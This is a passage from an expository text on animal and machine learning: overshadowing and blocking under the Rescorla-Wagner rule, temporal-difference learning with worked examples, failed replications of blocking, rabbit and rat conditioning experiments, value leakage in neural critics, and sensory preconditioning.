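Now suppose both cues are new and the tone is more salient, with a learning rate of 0.2 compared with 0.1 for the light.

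| Trial | Error | Tone's value afterwards | Light's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| In the long run | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The same error updates the values of both cues, so the tone always gains twice as much as the light. Learning stops when the two values add up to 1, which leaves the tone with two thirds and the light with one third. The light would eventually have reached 1 if it had been trained alone. When a cue gains less value because it is trained with a more noticeable one, the effect is called overshadowing.

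Both results follow from one formula for where a cue ends up after long training in the same company:

final Vᵢ = starting Vᵢ + (αᵢ / Σα) × (r − starting ΣV)

The bracket on the right is the part of the reward that the learner did not predict when the cues were first presented together. Each cue gains a share of it in proportion to its learning rate. If Kamin's noise had reached only half its full value when the light was added, and the two were equally salient, each would gain half of the remaining half, leaving the noise at 0.75 and the light at 0.25. This is the partial blocking he saw after four noise trials. If the noise has already reached its full value of 1 and the outcome doubles to 2 when the light is added, the unpredicted part is 1, and the light gains 0.5.

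Pavlov had already reported overshadowing, but Kamin suspected that some of Pavlov's dogs had met the stronger cue in earlier experiments, which would make the result a case of blocking. He trained new rats with the light and a much quieter noise of 50 decibels. After eight trials, the light scored 0.03 and the noise 0.42. Kamin saw the two effects as one process, in which the rats learn about the stronger cue so fast that the shock stops surprising them before they have learned much about the weaker one.

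As he expected on this account, the overshadowing disappeared when he used the stronger shock, which makes rats learn quickly about any cue. Another explanation is possible under the formula, which gives the weak cue the same fraction of the total whatever the strength of the shock. Even a small fraction of a very bad outcome may be enough to stop a rat from pressing, and a score that cannot go below 0 would then not show the difference between the cues.

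The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts that the two-to-one division of value will last however long training continues, but Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) cite experiments on thirsty animals' licking in which overshadowing shrank as training went on. It also shrank when the cues lasted longer, when trials were close together, and when the outcome followed the cues less reliably. The rule describes the early division of value better than the final one, at least in those experiments.

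### Competition for second-order value

In TD learning, too, all the cues present share one prediction error, and that error includes the predicted value of whatever comes next. Cues should therefore compete for value that comes from another cue, just as they compete for value that comes from food.

Leyland and Mackintosh tested this in *Blocking of first- and second-order autoshaping in pigeons* (1978), which Todd and Holmes describe. Pigeons will peck at a small disc, or key, if it lights up before food arrives. The birds first learned that a red key light preceded food. They then learned that the red light followed a background cue, which was a click for some birds and a general brightening of the box for others. Finally, a white key light came on together with a background cue, and the red light followed. One group got the background cue that already predicted red, and the control group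 got the other one. Pecking at the white key developed more slowly in the first group than in the control group.

The TD equation gives this result. Suppose the red light has a value of 1, maintained by separate food trials, and the discount factor is 0.9. The value of a click that reliably precedes the red light rises to 0.9. When the white light is then presented with the click, the error is 0.9 × 1 − (0.9 + 0) = 0, so the white light gains no value. If the click were untrained, the error would be 0.9, and the two cues would share that value.

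An unpublished doctoral dissertation by Bombace (1982), which Todd and Holmes also review, combined the two kinds of learning in rats. A noise that had come before shocks reduced second-order learning about a light. In the reverse case, rats feared a noise only because it had come before a frightening tone, and the noise still reduced what they learned about a light when the noise and light were presented together and followed by shock. So a cue with only borrowed value can reduce learning about a cue that does come just before the outcome. The evidence is thin, and in the reverse case the groups differed only late in testing, but the result is what one would expect if borrowed and direct value are the same quantity. Todd and Holmes suggest that this quantity is either the emotion or the response that the cues produce.

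Blocking has also been reported between cues that had no value for the animal. Rats that already knew that one neutral cue led to a second seemed to learn less about a third cue added to the first. They may have paid less attention to the third cue because it came with a familiar one. But if this was blocking, animals must compute errors in predicting events as well as value, since all the values here were zero.

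### Information and favoured pairings

Kamin's explanation drew partly on a 1962 experiment by David Egger and Neal Miller, who asked whether a cue must add information before an animal will work for it. Their rats received food after two overlapping cues, one of which began slightly earlier. The later cue was reliable but redundant, because the earlier one had already signalled food. When rats could later press a bar to produce one of the cues, they pressed less for the redundant cue than for the earlier one. For a second group, the earlier cue sometimes appeared alone without food, so only the later cue reliably predicted food. These rats pressed more for the later cue than the first group did.

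When reward is delayed, the cues' starting times also matter, but the role of information can be shown with two cues that start together. Suppose trials in which both cues come before a reward of 1 alternate with trials in which the first cue comes alone and nothing follows. The unrewarded trials keep lowering the first cue's value, which leaves part of the reward unpredicted when both appear. The second cue's value rises to make up the difference until the second cue is worth 1 and the first is worth 0. The barista could solve the problem of the missing dollar in the same way, by waiting for a morning when the two customers came in separately.

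Some cues have an advantage that neither order nor information explains. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a flash and a click at each lick. Some of the rats later became sick from X-rays or a drug, while others received electric shocks. Garcia and Koelling then offered the rats flavoured water without the flash and click, and plain water with the flash and click. The rats that had been sick avoided the flavoured water but readily drank the plain water, while the shocked rats did the opposite.

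So salience cannot be a fixed property of the cue. If the flavour had simply been more noticeable than the flash and click, both groups should have avoided it more. The learning rate has to depend on the pairing of cue and outcome, and be high for taste and nausea but low for taste and shock. This bias is useful to a rat because taste is a better sign of spoiled food than sound is. It is the only influence discussed here that tends to favour real causes, and it came from evolution rather than from anything the rats learned in the box.

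### Fifteen failures to find blocking

Every theory of learning came to be expected to explain blocking. In 2016, however, Maes, Boddez and colleagues reported in *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* that they had tried fifteen times to produce it in mice and rats, and that none of the attempts gave a significant result. They had wanted a reliable procedure for studying the brain processes behind blocking. Their experiments, run in Leuven and Los Angeles, used both food and shock. Unlike Kamin's basic control group, their control animals learned about a different cue before the compound trials, so they were as used to the food or shock as the other animals were.

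For the last attempt, Maes and colleagues copied a published success as closely as they could, registered the plan in advance and used 60 rats. They had a better than 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one originally reported, but they found no sign of blocking. The combined data from all fifteen experiments were nearly eight times as likely if there was no blocking as if there was. They still accept that blocking is real, but argue that it depends on conditions nobody has yet worked out, and that journals may have made it look more dependable than it is by publishing mainly the successes.

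In *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, Soto replied that most of these results were to be expected. In ten of the experiments, both the established cue and the added cue were sounds. Several recent models propose that animals tend to treat a combination of similar cues as something new. If a tone has a value of 1, the combination of tone and clicker might then have a value of only 0.5. The error would be 0.5 instead of 0, and learning would continue. In three more experiments, the control animals hardly responded to the added cue, so there was little responding for blocking to reduce. The remaining two experiments both tried to block a tone with a light in mice, and earlier work had found tones hard to block with lights.

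Soto's argument about similar cues is supported by a simulation published in 2014, so he did not invent it to explain the failures away. But he concedes that, as far as he knew, nobody had tested the prediction directly, and other experimenters had obtained blocking with two sounds. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, sides with Soto but cites an experiment in which pigeons showed blocking whether the cues came from the same sense or different ones. Seraganian also complains that Maes and colleagues averaged their results over several unrewarded test trials, during which any difference between the groups would fade. This complaint carries little weight, because Kamin gave four test trials as well and wrote that including all of them would not have changed his conclusions.

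The 60-rat experiment found no blocking. The added cue was a light, and the rats in both groups barely responded to it. When the experimenters later paired the light alone with food, the rats began to learn about it within a day. Maes and colleagues conclude that the sound had overshadowed the light equally in both groups, so the light gained little value whether or not the rats had already learned about the sound.

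In *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative* (2018), their reply to Soto, Maes and colleagues call for experiments that vary the suspected conditions one at a time. That seems right. Many kinds of experiment support competition between cues, but the near-total blocking in Kamin's rats seems to be one end of a range. In a critic that adds up fixed features, blocking follows from the arithmetic. But a neural network can form a new feature for a combination of cues, much as animals do in Soto's models, so experiments are needed to find out how far one cue blocks another in a network.

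### Attention as an alternative explanation

Blocking does not by itself show that animals compute a shared error. Pearce and Hall (1980) distinguish theories in which a predicted shock no longer produces learning, as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, from theories in which the cue becomes harder to learn about. In 1975, Nicholas Mackintosh proposed that an animal pays more attention to the cue that best predicts the outcome and less to the rest. Each cue's value then changes according to its own error, r − Vᵢ, but the learning rate of a poor predictor falls towards zero. In Pearce and Hall's own theory, a cue's learning rate depends on how surprising the outcome was the last time the cue appeared, so the animal stops learning about the cue once the outcome is no longer surprising.

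Both attention theories predict normal learning about the redundant cue on the first compound trial, because the animal has to experience that cue before it can start to ignore it. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts blocking from the first trial. Mizunami, Terao and Alvarez (2018), in *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect*, report a test of this difference in crickets. The crickets learned that one cue, either an odour or a visual pattern, signalled water, and then had a single trial with both cues. Afterwards they did not respond to the added cue, while control crickets learned about it normally from one trial. The result favours the shared-error explanation, at least in crickets learning about water.

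Kamin's results with rats are less clear. To detect learning that his usual test might miss, he paired the light alone with shock after the blocking procedure and measured how fast the rats learned. Rats that had seen the light in eight compound trials had a median score of 0.28 over four such pairings, against 0.38 for rats new to the light. Rats that had seen it in only one compound trial also scored 0.28. So the rats learned a little about the light on the first compound trial and nothing measurable after that, as attention theories would suggest. A shared error can also explain this, because the rats' fear dipped when the light first appeared, so the shock would have been slightly surprising. The rats given eight compound trials later learned about the light as fast as those given one, which counts against the idea that the extra seven trials taught them to ignore it, although the absence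 of the noise may have revived their attention.

Another of Kamin's results fits neither the plain rule nor a simple loss of attention. On compound trials he gave some rats an unexpected second shock five seconds after the usual one, and they learned about the light. The second shock did not speed up learning in rats with no earlier training, so it wasn't acting as a stronger punishment. Kamin thought the surprise might make a rat review what had just happened, an idea close to the backward search that Jeong and colleagues later proposed. The surprise might instead have made the rats more alert on the next trial, and this experiment doesn't rule out either explanation.

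The theories differ most about what happens when circumstances change. According to attention theories, the animal has learned to ignore a blocked cue, so it may be slow to notice when the cue starts to matter. In theories where cues share a prediction error and learning rates are fixed, the blocked cue starts gaining value as soon as the old prediction fails.

### What wins

On either view, learners tend to value the cues they learned about first, salient cues, and cues that add information about the reward. Whether a cue causes the reward makes no difference, except where a built-in bias favours the cause, such as the rat's tendency to link taste with sickness. Kamin's equipment delivered the shocks on a programme, so neither the noise nor the light caused them, yet the rats trained with the noise first feared the noise and not the light.

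The same arithmetic shows how the coin experiment could go wrong in a critic with one feature for the coin and one for its usual place. If both features start at zero and the critic learns about the place twice as fast, the place ends with two thirds of the value and the coin with one third. If the critic has already learned to value the place fully before it can recognise a coin, the coin gains no value, even though touching the coin earns the reward.

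## Delayed reward and the pull towards the earliest reliable cue

An agent reaches the coin and its usual place at the same time, so a critic can only divide the value between these two cues. Most cues come one after another, followed by the reward. Their order then matters as well as their salience, and a cue that starts earlier can take value from one the learner already knows.

### Ten rooms before the reward

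In one example, an agent walks through ten rooms in order and receives a reward of 1 as it leaves room 10. Its critic has one feature for each room, every value starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and there is no discounting.

On the first walk, every prediction error is 0 until the agent leaves room 10, when the error is 1 and the room's value rises to 0.5. On the second walk, the agent goes from room 9, worth 0, into room 10, worth 0.5, so the value of room 9 rises to 0.25. Value reaches one more room on each walk, and each newly reached room first gains half as much as the previous one did. Room 1 first gains value on the tenth walk, when it rises to 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. It does not reach half its correct value until the nineteenth walk.

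Eligibility traces speed this up. Each feature leaves a trace when it is active, and every new error changes that feature's weight in proportion to what remains of the trace. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which a trace shrinks by a factor of γλ at each step. The setting λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. When λ is 0, the trace vanishes at once, which leaves the one-step TD rule. When λ is 0.9, the first walk already gives room 1 a value of 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.19.

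A Monte Carlo learner waits until the walk is over, then compares each prediction with the total discounted reward that followed, called the return, rather than with later predictions. The return is 1 from every room, so the predictions for all ten rooms rise to 0.5 after the first walk. Traces with λ set to 1 give the same result.

| Room | One-step TD, after 1 walk | Traces with λ = 0.9, after 1 walk | Full return, after 1 walk | One-step TD, after 10 walks |
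|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.989 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.377 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0.001 |

Animals may have something similar. Subramanian and colleagues cite recordings of trace-like signals in several brain areas, including the prefrontal cortex and the striatum.

Full returns look good here because nothing in the ten rooms is random. In chess, games that pass through the same position can end differently, so full returns from that position vary, whereas a one-step target involves only one uncertain step. Richard Sutton compared the two approaches in 1988 on a random walk over five states, and TD learned faster from less data. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) found a related difference in networks that score a robot's progress. For a successful attempt, the Monte Carlo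 version gave high scores throughout, while the TD version distinguished the early, uncertain moments from those close to success.

The methods also differ in how they treat a cue that never leads to reward. In the earlier example, a new light is followed by a tone with a value of 1, and no food comes afterwards. One-step TD raises the light's value to 0.45 on the first trial. A Monte Carlo learner compares its prediction for the light, 0, with the food that followed, also 0, and changes nothing. With traces and λ at 1, the light gains 0.45 when the tone starts and loses 0.45 when no food follows the tone. At λ = 0.9, it keeps 0.045. In these methods, then, second-order conditioning comes from bootstrapping, and long traces nearly eliminate it. Long traces don't remove the value of cues such as the finished sudoku, which did come before reward.

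### Mistakes travel back too

Bootstrapping carries errors backwards along with value. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) derives how fast these errors build up. If each one-step prediction is typically off by 0.1, and the errors are unrelated to one another, the error at the start of a 100-step chain is about √100 × 0.1 = 1, as large as the reward. The training loss reflects only the one-step error of 0.1, so, as the paper notes, a small training loss does not guarantee a small error in value.

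*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) reports this pattern in trained networks, where one-step learners had much larger value errors than learners that counted 64 steps of real reward before bootstrapping, even though their TD errors were similar. Longer steps help because value passes through fewer bootstrapped estimates, so less error accumulates. By the formula in *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026), looking ten steps ahead instead of one, with a discount factor of 0.99, shrinks the accumulated error almost tenfold.

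The drawback is that the learner now relies on ten recorded actions in a row, which may be worse than those the agent would currently choose. In *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026), performance on the longest maze in a standard set peaked at four steps and then declined. One-step TD solved none of the five tasks in that maze, while a method that also checked predictions far apart in time against each other succeeded in 75.7 per cent of attempts.

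### A cue that starts one step earlier

Suppose a critic has learned a weight of 1 for a green light, g, that comes on just before a reward of 1. A designer then adds a chime, c, which starts one step before the light and stays on until the reward. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and the critic estimates value by adding up the weights of the features present.

On the first trial with the chime, the light's arrival causes an error of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the chime gains 0.45 by second-order conditioning. One step later, the chime and the light together predict 1.45, but the reward is 1. The error is −0.45, so each loses 0.225.

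| Trial | Error when the light starts | Error when the reward arrives | Chime's weight afterwards | Light's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.45 | 0.225 | 0.775 |
| 2 | 0.675 | −0.338 | 0.394 | 0.606 |
| 3 | 0.506 | −0.253 | 0.520 | 0.480 |
| 10 | 0.068 | −0.034 | 0.849 | 0.151 |
| In the long run | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The chime gains more value at the start of the light than it loses at the reward, while the light can only lose value. The light ends with a tenth of its original value, although the reward has followed it on every trial and the critic learned about it first. If the chime had started with the light instead of one step earlier, the light would have blocked it completely.

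Monte Carlo learning would arrive at the same weights. The correct prediction is 0.9 while the chime is on alone and 1 when both cues are on, so the chime's weight must be 0.9 and the light's 0.1. Bootstrapping affects how the weights reach these values, but the chime takes over because the contributions of features that overlap in time are added together.

If the chime stops as the light starts, their weights are never added together in one prediction. The light keeps its weight of 1, and the chime's weight settles at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

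Checking the critic only on ordinary trials would miss the takeover, because the prediction just before the reward is 1 before the chime is introduced and 1 again once learning has settled. Detecting the takeover requires presenting the light alone.

### The test with rabbits

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto published a forerunner of the TD model in 1981. In one of their simulations, a fully trained cue lost all its value after they added a new cue that started before it. In *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning*, Sutton and Barto (1987) admit that they had not realised at the time that this prediction was new and surprising.

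Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham (1987), in *Temporal primacy overrides prior training in serial compound conditioning*, tested it on rabbits. A rabbit has a third eyelid, the nictitating membrane, and learns to close it when a cue signals a shock near the eye. In the first experiment, 16 of 32 rabbits were trained for four days with a half-second cue that ended in a shock. The cue was a tone for half of them and a flashing light for the rest. For the next 12 days, the other kind of cue came on two seconds before the shock. For eight of the trained rabbits, it stayed on until the shock, like the chime. For the other eight, it lasted half a second and was followed by a second with no cue before the trained cue began. The remaining 16 rabbits went through the same 12 days without the earlier training.

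Each day the experimenters presented the trained cue alone three times. The rabbits' responses to it fell from 77 to 53 per cent of these tests when the new cue overlapped with it, and from 81 to 40 per cent when there was a gap between the two cues. The 1981 model had predicted a fall only for the overlapping cues. Kehoe and colleagues suggested that responses also fell with a gap because a trace of the new cue outlasts the cue and so still competes when the shock comes.

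A second experiment, also with 32 rabbits, varied the gap to see how long this trace lasts. One group continued with only the trained cue and the shock, to check whether responding would have fallen anyway, which the first experiment had left open. Responding in that group stayed above 90 per cent. In the other groups it ended at 8 per cent with no gap, 49 per cent with a one-second gap and 81 per cent with a two-second gap. Some rabbits in the no-gap group had learned the original cue poorly, but responding in the five that had learned it well still fell from 92 to 13 per cent.

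Most other theories of the time could not explain this. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the trained cue should have kept its value and blocked learning about the new one. Under the attention theories, an animal can stop learning about a familiar cue but should keep what it has already learned.

The model predicted less accurately where the lost value would go. In the calculation above, the early cue (the chime) ends up with nearly all of it. But the rabbits in the no-gap group ended up responding 5 per cent of the time to the early cue, 8 per cent to the trained cue alone and 92 per cent to the whole sequence. They may have valued the early cue but waited to close the eyelid, because closing it too soon would block their view. Kehoe and colleagues suggest instead that the rabbits treated the two cues together as a separate stimulus, which took value from both. Soto raised the same possibility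 about blocking.

Two other findings complicate this account. The trained cue weakly blocked the early one, which under the model should happen only if the two start together. In the groups with a one-second gap in the first experiment, responses to the early cue never rose above 20 per cent in the trained rabbits but reached 42 per cent in the untrained ones. Also, in 1981 Kehoe's group used almost the same sequence without a gap, with cues of 0.4 seconds instead of 0.5, and responding to the trained cue stayed high through six sessions. Kehoe and colleagues cite evidence that slightly longer cues make rabbits more likely to treat a pair as a unit. That might explain the difference, but they did not test it.

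Sutton and Barto ran the same test on their full TD model. The trained cue began with a weight of 1.653 and lost only part of it, which they considered slightly closer to the rabbits' behavior than the total loss in the older model. The experiments therefore confirm that an early cue can take away a trained cue's power to produce a response, but they are weaker evidence that this power passes to the early cue.

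### When the trained cue comes first

In *The serial blocking effect*, Mahmud, Petrov and colleagues (2019) reversed the order. They trained 12 rats with a 30-second light, a 30-second empty interval and then a shock. Once the rats feared the light, a clicker filled the interval before the shock. Twelve control rats received only this second phase. Another 24 rats went through an ordinary blocking experiment, with the light and the clicker on together.

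The trained rats froze less at the clicker than the control rats did, and blocking was about as strong as in the ordinary version. The difference appeared by the second trial with the clicker. So a cue that fills the last 30 seconds before a shock may gain little value if an earlier cue already signals the shock.

A critic with a single feature for the light would give the clicker the full value, because the light is off by the time the clicker plays and nothing would predict the shock at that point. The rats did not do this, so they must have kept some trace of the light across the interval. They may have had features for the time since the light, such as "20 seconds after the light", which already had value when the clicker was added. Which cue counts as the earliest therefore depends on which features last through the interval.

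On the first test trial, the control rats froze more at the light than the trained rats did, although the trained rats had experienced more pairings of light and shock. Mahmud and colleagues explain this by second-order conditioning. The clicker had gained more value in the control rats, so more value passed back to the light that preceded it. The difference in freezing was not significant over the whole test, so they followed it up in a second experiment.

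The experiment used 37 rats, one of which was excluded as an outlier. In one group, a first cue led directly to a second and then to the shock. In another, the interval after the first cue was empty. A third group received both cues together, followed by the empty interval. The rats with the unbroken sequence feared the first cue most. Among them, those that froze more at the second cue during training also froze more at the first cue in the test, with a correlation of 0.67. Sutton and Barto's simulations of the TD model showed the same effect. Filling an empty delay with a second cue made the first cue gain value faster and reach a higher final value.

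These results are consistent with those from the rabbits. A trained cue blocks a new cue that starts at the same time or later, but does little to block one that starts earlier.

### Situations that look alike

The critic in the ten rooms had a separate feature for each room, so learning about one room could change its prediction for another only if the agent walked between them. A neural network shares its weights across situations, so changing one prediction also changes the predictions for similar inputs. The network can then predict value in places that never lead to reward.

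Penedones, Vincent and colleagues call this leakage propagation in *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (2018). They gave a small network the coordinates of a simulated agent that wandered at random through a walled space. In one layout, a wall divided the space into two rooms, and only the lower room contained a reward. The agent could not cross the wall, so the correct value everywhere in the upper room was 0.

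They trained one network by TD and another on full returns (Monte Carlo), both on 100 walks of up to 2,000 steps. Both networks made errors beside the wall, because points on either side have nearly the same coordinates and a smooth function cannot easily give them very different values. The Monte Carlo network's errors stayed near the wall. The TD network overestimated value across the upper room, because it used the inflated predictions near the wall as targets for points further away, and the predictions at those points as targets for points further still. Its estimates for the lower room seemed to fall in exchange.

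They also worked out a simple case exactly. An agent moves back and forth along a row of states that contain no reward, but the network is stuck with a wrong value of 1 at the end beside the wall. The value that TD settles on shrinks by a constant factor r with each step away from it:

r = (1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)) / (2pγ)

Here p is the probability of a step away from the wall, q is the probability of a step towards it, and r is the fraction of the mistake that remains with each step of distance from the wall. If p is 0.4 and γ is 0.9, r is 0.73, and 5 per cent of the mistake remains ten steps from the wall. If γ is 0.99, r is 0.96, and 64 per cent remains. Systems that need to learn from late reward need a high γ, so leaked value travels furthest in them. For critics that estimate value as a weighted sum of features, a 1997 theorem limits the final error, which at γ = 0.99 is at most about seven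 times the smallest error those features allow.

A better description of the situation reduces the leak. Penedones and colleagues used the map to move the two sides of each wall apart in the input. The TD network's values then changed sharply at the walls, and its error fell greatly. They had some success without the map, by first training a network to judge how many steps separate two states. In another version, the network first learned the average future position of the agent from each starting point. That worked only if it learned those averages from full returns, because learning them by TD would have brought the leak back.

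It is uncertain how far this applies to large networks. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, found that TD tends to produce networks that generalise too little between states, the opposite of what they saw in supervised learning. Such a network might spread less value between states that merely look alike, but it would also apply less of what it has correctly learned to new situations. The training method may also affect which features a network learns, since *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives evidence that features learned by TD differ from those learned from full returns.

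*Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (Penedones et al., 2019) proposes a learner that decides state by state whether to trust a bootstrapped target. The learner keeps a range of plausible values for each state and uses a TD target only if it falls within that range. Lengthening the traces is simpler, but a moderate increase may not help. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) analyses a control problem in which the learner cannot see everything that affects later costs. The harm from bootstrapping was almost the same at every λ up to 0.95, a value many practitioners would consider cautious, and disappeared by about 0.99. No setting of λ is safe for every problem, because the trace has to outlast whatever the learner's description of the state omits.

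### A thought that lasts through the delay

In people, the longest-lasting feature may be a plan. Byrnes gives the example of feeling cold, deciding to fetch a sweater and walking upstairs for half a minute before putting it on. The surroundings change at every step, and one-step TD would have to pass value back through all of these changes. But the idea of getting the sweater stays in mind throughout. When the warmth arrives, the error can directly raise the value of that idea, which was already present at the bottom of the stairs.

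In the ten-room example, if one extra feature is active from room 1 to room 10, its weight rises to 0.5 on the first walk. On the second walk the agent predicts 0.5 as soon as it enters room 1, which takes 19 walks without the feature. Byrnes supports this step with an everyday example rather than an experiment, and the traces in Kehoe's rabbits faded within a few seconds. But the step follows from the learning rule if the brain represents the plan in much the same way from beginning to end. A plan would then have the same advantage as the chime over every cue met along the way. It would also receive credit whether or not it was based on what made the outcome good.

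Value collects at the earliest cue that reliably predicts the reward. It goes no further back because nothing predicts that cue. A later cue keeps its own value if the early one has faded by the time the later one starts. If the early cue is still present, the later one keeps only the part of the prediction that the early cue could not supply. That part is larger when the early cue is unreliable. If the light and the reward follow the chime only half the time, the weights settle at 0.45 for the chime and 0.55 for the light. The part is also larger when the early cue starts long before the later one. If the chime starts ten steps before the light, its single weight applies to all ten steps, and one-step TD leaves the chime with 0.47 and the light with 0.53.

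## Stored value and inferred value

The chime and the green light gained or lost value only on trials in which they appeared, but some cues become attractive without appearing in a trial. Suppose a student knows that the number 14 bus stops at an old mill, and then hears that the mill has become a cinema. The bus is now worth catching, although the student has never taken it to see a film.

The student has inferred the value of the bus. A learner works out an inferred value at the moment of use, from a model of what leads to what and how good the outcomes are. A stored value is a number from past learning that the learner looks up when it meets the cue. Every critic described so far relies on stored values. Researchers also call stored value "cached" or "model-free", and inferred value "model-based".

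Looking up a stored value is faster than tracing consequences through a model, but a model is easier to update when something changes. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predictive representations* that if a road closes or a reward changes, a learner with a model can usually correct the part that is now wrong and keep the rest. A learner with stored values has to relearn every value the change affects.

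### The same pairings in the opposite order

Sensory preconditioning is the standard way to look for inferred value in animals. It uses the same two kinds of trial as second-order conditioning but in reverse order.

| Procedure | First phase | Second phase | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order conditioning | Tone, then food | Light, then tone | Light alone |
| Sensory preconditioning | Light, then tone | Tone, then food | Light alone |

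W. J. Brogden named sensory preconditioning in 1939. He presented a bell and a light together to dogs, then paired one of them with a shock to the leg, and found that the other could also make the dogs lift the leg. In the version with rats, a first cue is followed by a second, and the second is then paired with food. The rats then go to the place where food arrives when they hear or see the first cue, although neither cue had any value when the rats last encountered the first.

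Plain TD learning predicts that this will not happen. In the first phase the light and the tone are both worth 0, so the error when the tone starts is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, and the light stays at 0 however many times the tone follows it. In the second phase the tone's value climbs to 1, but the rule updates only the values of cues that are present or have left a trace. The rat may not have seen the light for days by then, so the light is still worth 0 at the test.

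In the first phase, a learner with a model records that the tone follows the light, even though it gains nothing by knowing this. In the second phase, it records that food follows the tone. When the light comes on, the learner combines these records and infers a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

### Learners between a lookup and a model

An animal can pass this test without a full model, because several learning rules extend TD just far enough to give the light some value.

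In the successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, the learner stores predictions about which situations will follow and keeps its estimates of reward separately. M(now, x) is how much it expects to visit situation x after the present one, with later visits counting for less. R(x) is the reward it expects on reaching x.

δ(x) = I(x) + γM(next, x) − M(now, x)

V(now) = the sum of M(now, x) × R(x) over all situations x

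I(x) is 1 if the next situation is x, and 0 otherwise. The learner changes M(now, x) by αδ(x), so this is TD learning with visits in place of reward. Because visits happen whether or not there is food, the learner can update M in the first phase. With a learning rate of 0.5, M(light, tone) is almost 1 after 12 pairings.

The result depends on how the learner divides up the trial. If the food arrives while the tone is playing, the learner may attach the reward to the tone. R(tone) then rises to 1, and the light's value becomes 1 × 1 = 1 without another light trial. The value is 1 rather than 0.9 because the food comes one step sooner. But if the learner treats the food as a separate situation that follows the tone, it fails to update the light's value, because its prediction of how often food follows the light is also a stored number, which was 0 in the first phase and has not changed since.

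Kalman TD keeps ordinary weights, but also tracks the uncertainty in each one and how those uncertainties are related. If the light leads to the tone without reward, the light's value should be 0.9 times the tone's. The tone's value is still uncertain, so Kalman TD records that the two weights should rise and fall together. When food later raises the tone's weight, the light's weight rises too, even though the light is absent.

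A simple case illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose the learner starts equally unsure about both weights and expects the reward on a single trial to vary randomly by as much as that initial uncertainty. After n pairings of light and tone, the light gains 0.9 × n/(n + 1) for each unit of value the tone gains, or 0.83 after 12 pairings.

The simplest remedy is replay, in which the learner applies the plain TD rule to remembered trials. Once the tone is worth 1, replaying one memory of the light followed by the tone produces an error of 0.9 and raises the light's value to 0.45. A few more replays bring it close to 0.9, so the light gains a stored value without appearing again.

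Planning programs often combine stored and inferred value. Carvalho and colleagues mention game-playing programs that use learned values to guide their search through future moves. If such a program looks ahead only from the light to the tone and then uses the tone's stored value, it will infer 0.9 for the light even if the food has since become poisonous. So an inferred value can also be out of date if the inference ends at a stored value.

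### Expecting food without working for the cue

Mediated learning is psychologists' version of replay. When the tone comes before food in the second phase, it may remind the animal of the light, and the remembered light may become linked with the food. If so, the preconditioned light would have stored value, and its effect on behaviour would require no inference at the test.

Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, tested whether rats would work to hear a preconditioned cue. They first played 22 rats two pairs of sounds, 12 times each. They then followed the second sound of one pair with two sugar pellets and the second sound of the other pair with nothing. Next, they removed the food tray and gave the rats two levers, each of which played one of the first sounds for two seconds. The rats pressed both levers rarely and about equally. When the levers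 played the second sounds instead, the rats pressed more for the one that had come before sugar.

The rats had learned the connection between the sounds. In a later test without levers, they spent more time at the food tray during the first sound of the sugar pair than during the first sound of the other pair. They expected food when they heard that first sound, but would not press a lever to hear it.

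Sharpe and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 new rats and the phases in reverse order, so that the first sound became a second-order cue. These rats did press for it, about as much as they pressed for the sound that had come directly before sugar. Both experiments used the same numbers of pairings. The rats therefore worked for a sound only if its partner already had value when they heard the two together, rather than gaining it later.

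Pressing a lever for a cue is a good test of stored value because animals in earlier experiments learned to press for a cue even after experimenters had made the food it predicted unwanted. But the result also raises a problem for the idea of inferred value. If the rats had worked out that the first sound was worth 0.9, they should have pressed for it too, and Sharpe and colleagues cite evidence that inferred value can support such pressing. They suggest that the preconditioned sound may call up knowledge of the food without automatically calling up its value. If so, sensory preconditioning shows that rats can infer what is coming, but it is less clear that the inference makes the cue attractive.

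### Dopamine without value

If a dopamine burst adds value to the cues before it, an artificial burst at the second of two cues should make the first worth working for. Sharpe and colleagues tested this in 2020, and their experiments provided the evidence for the objection to TD in the earlier discussion of dopamine. They used 16 rats, half of which carried a protein that let a laser switch on their dopamine neurons. All the rats learned that a visual cue led to a sound. The experimenters then added a new cue to the visual one. Normally the visual cue would have blocked learning about the new cue, but on these trials the laser switched on the neurons for one second as the sound began.

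After the sound had been paired with sugar, the rats with the protein went to the food tray more during the added cue than during a comparison cue, while the other rats did not. The rats with the protein had learned from the bursts that the added cue led to the sound. But they did not press a lever more for the added cue than for the comparison cue, though they readily pressed for the sound and for the stimulation itself.

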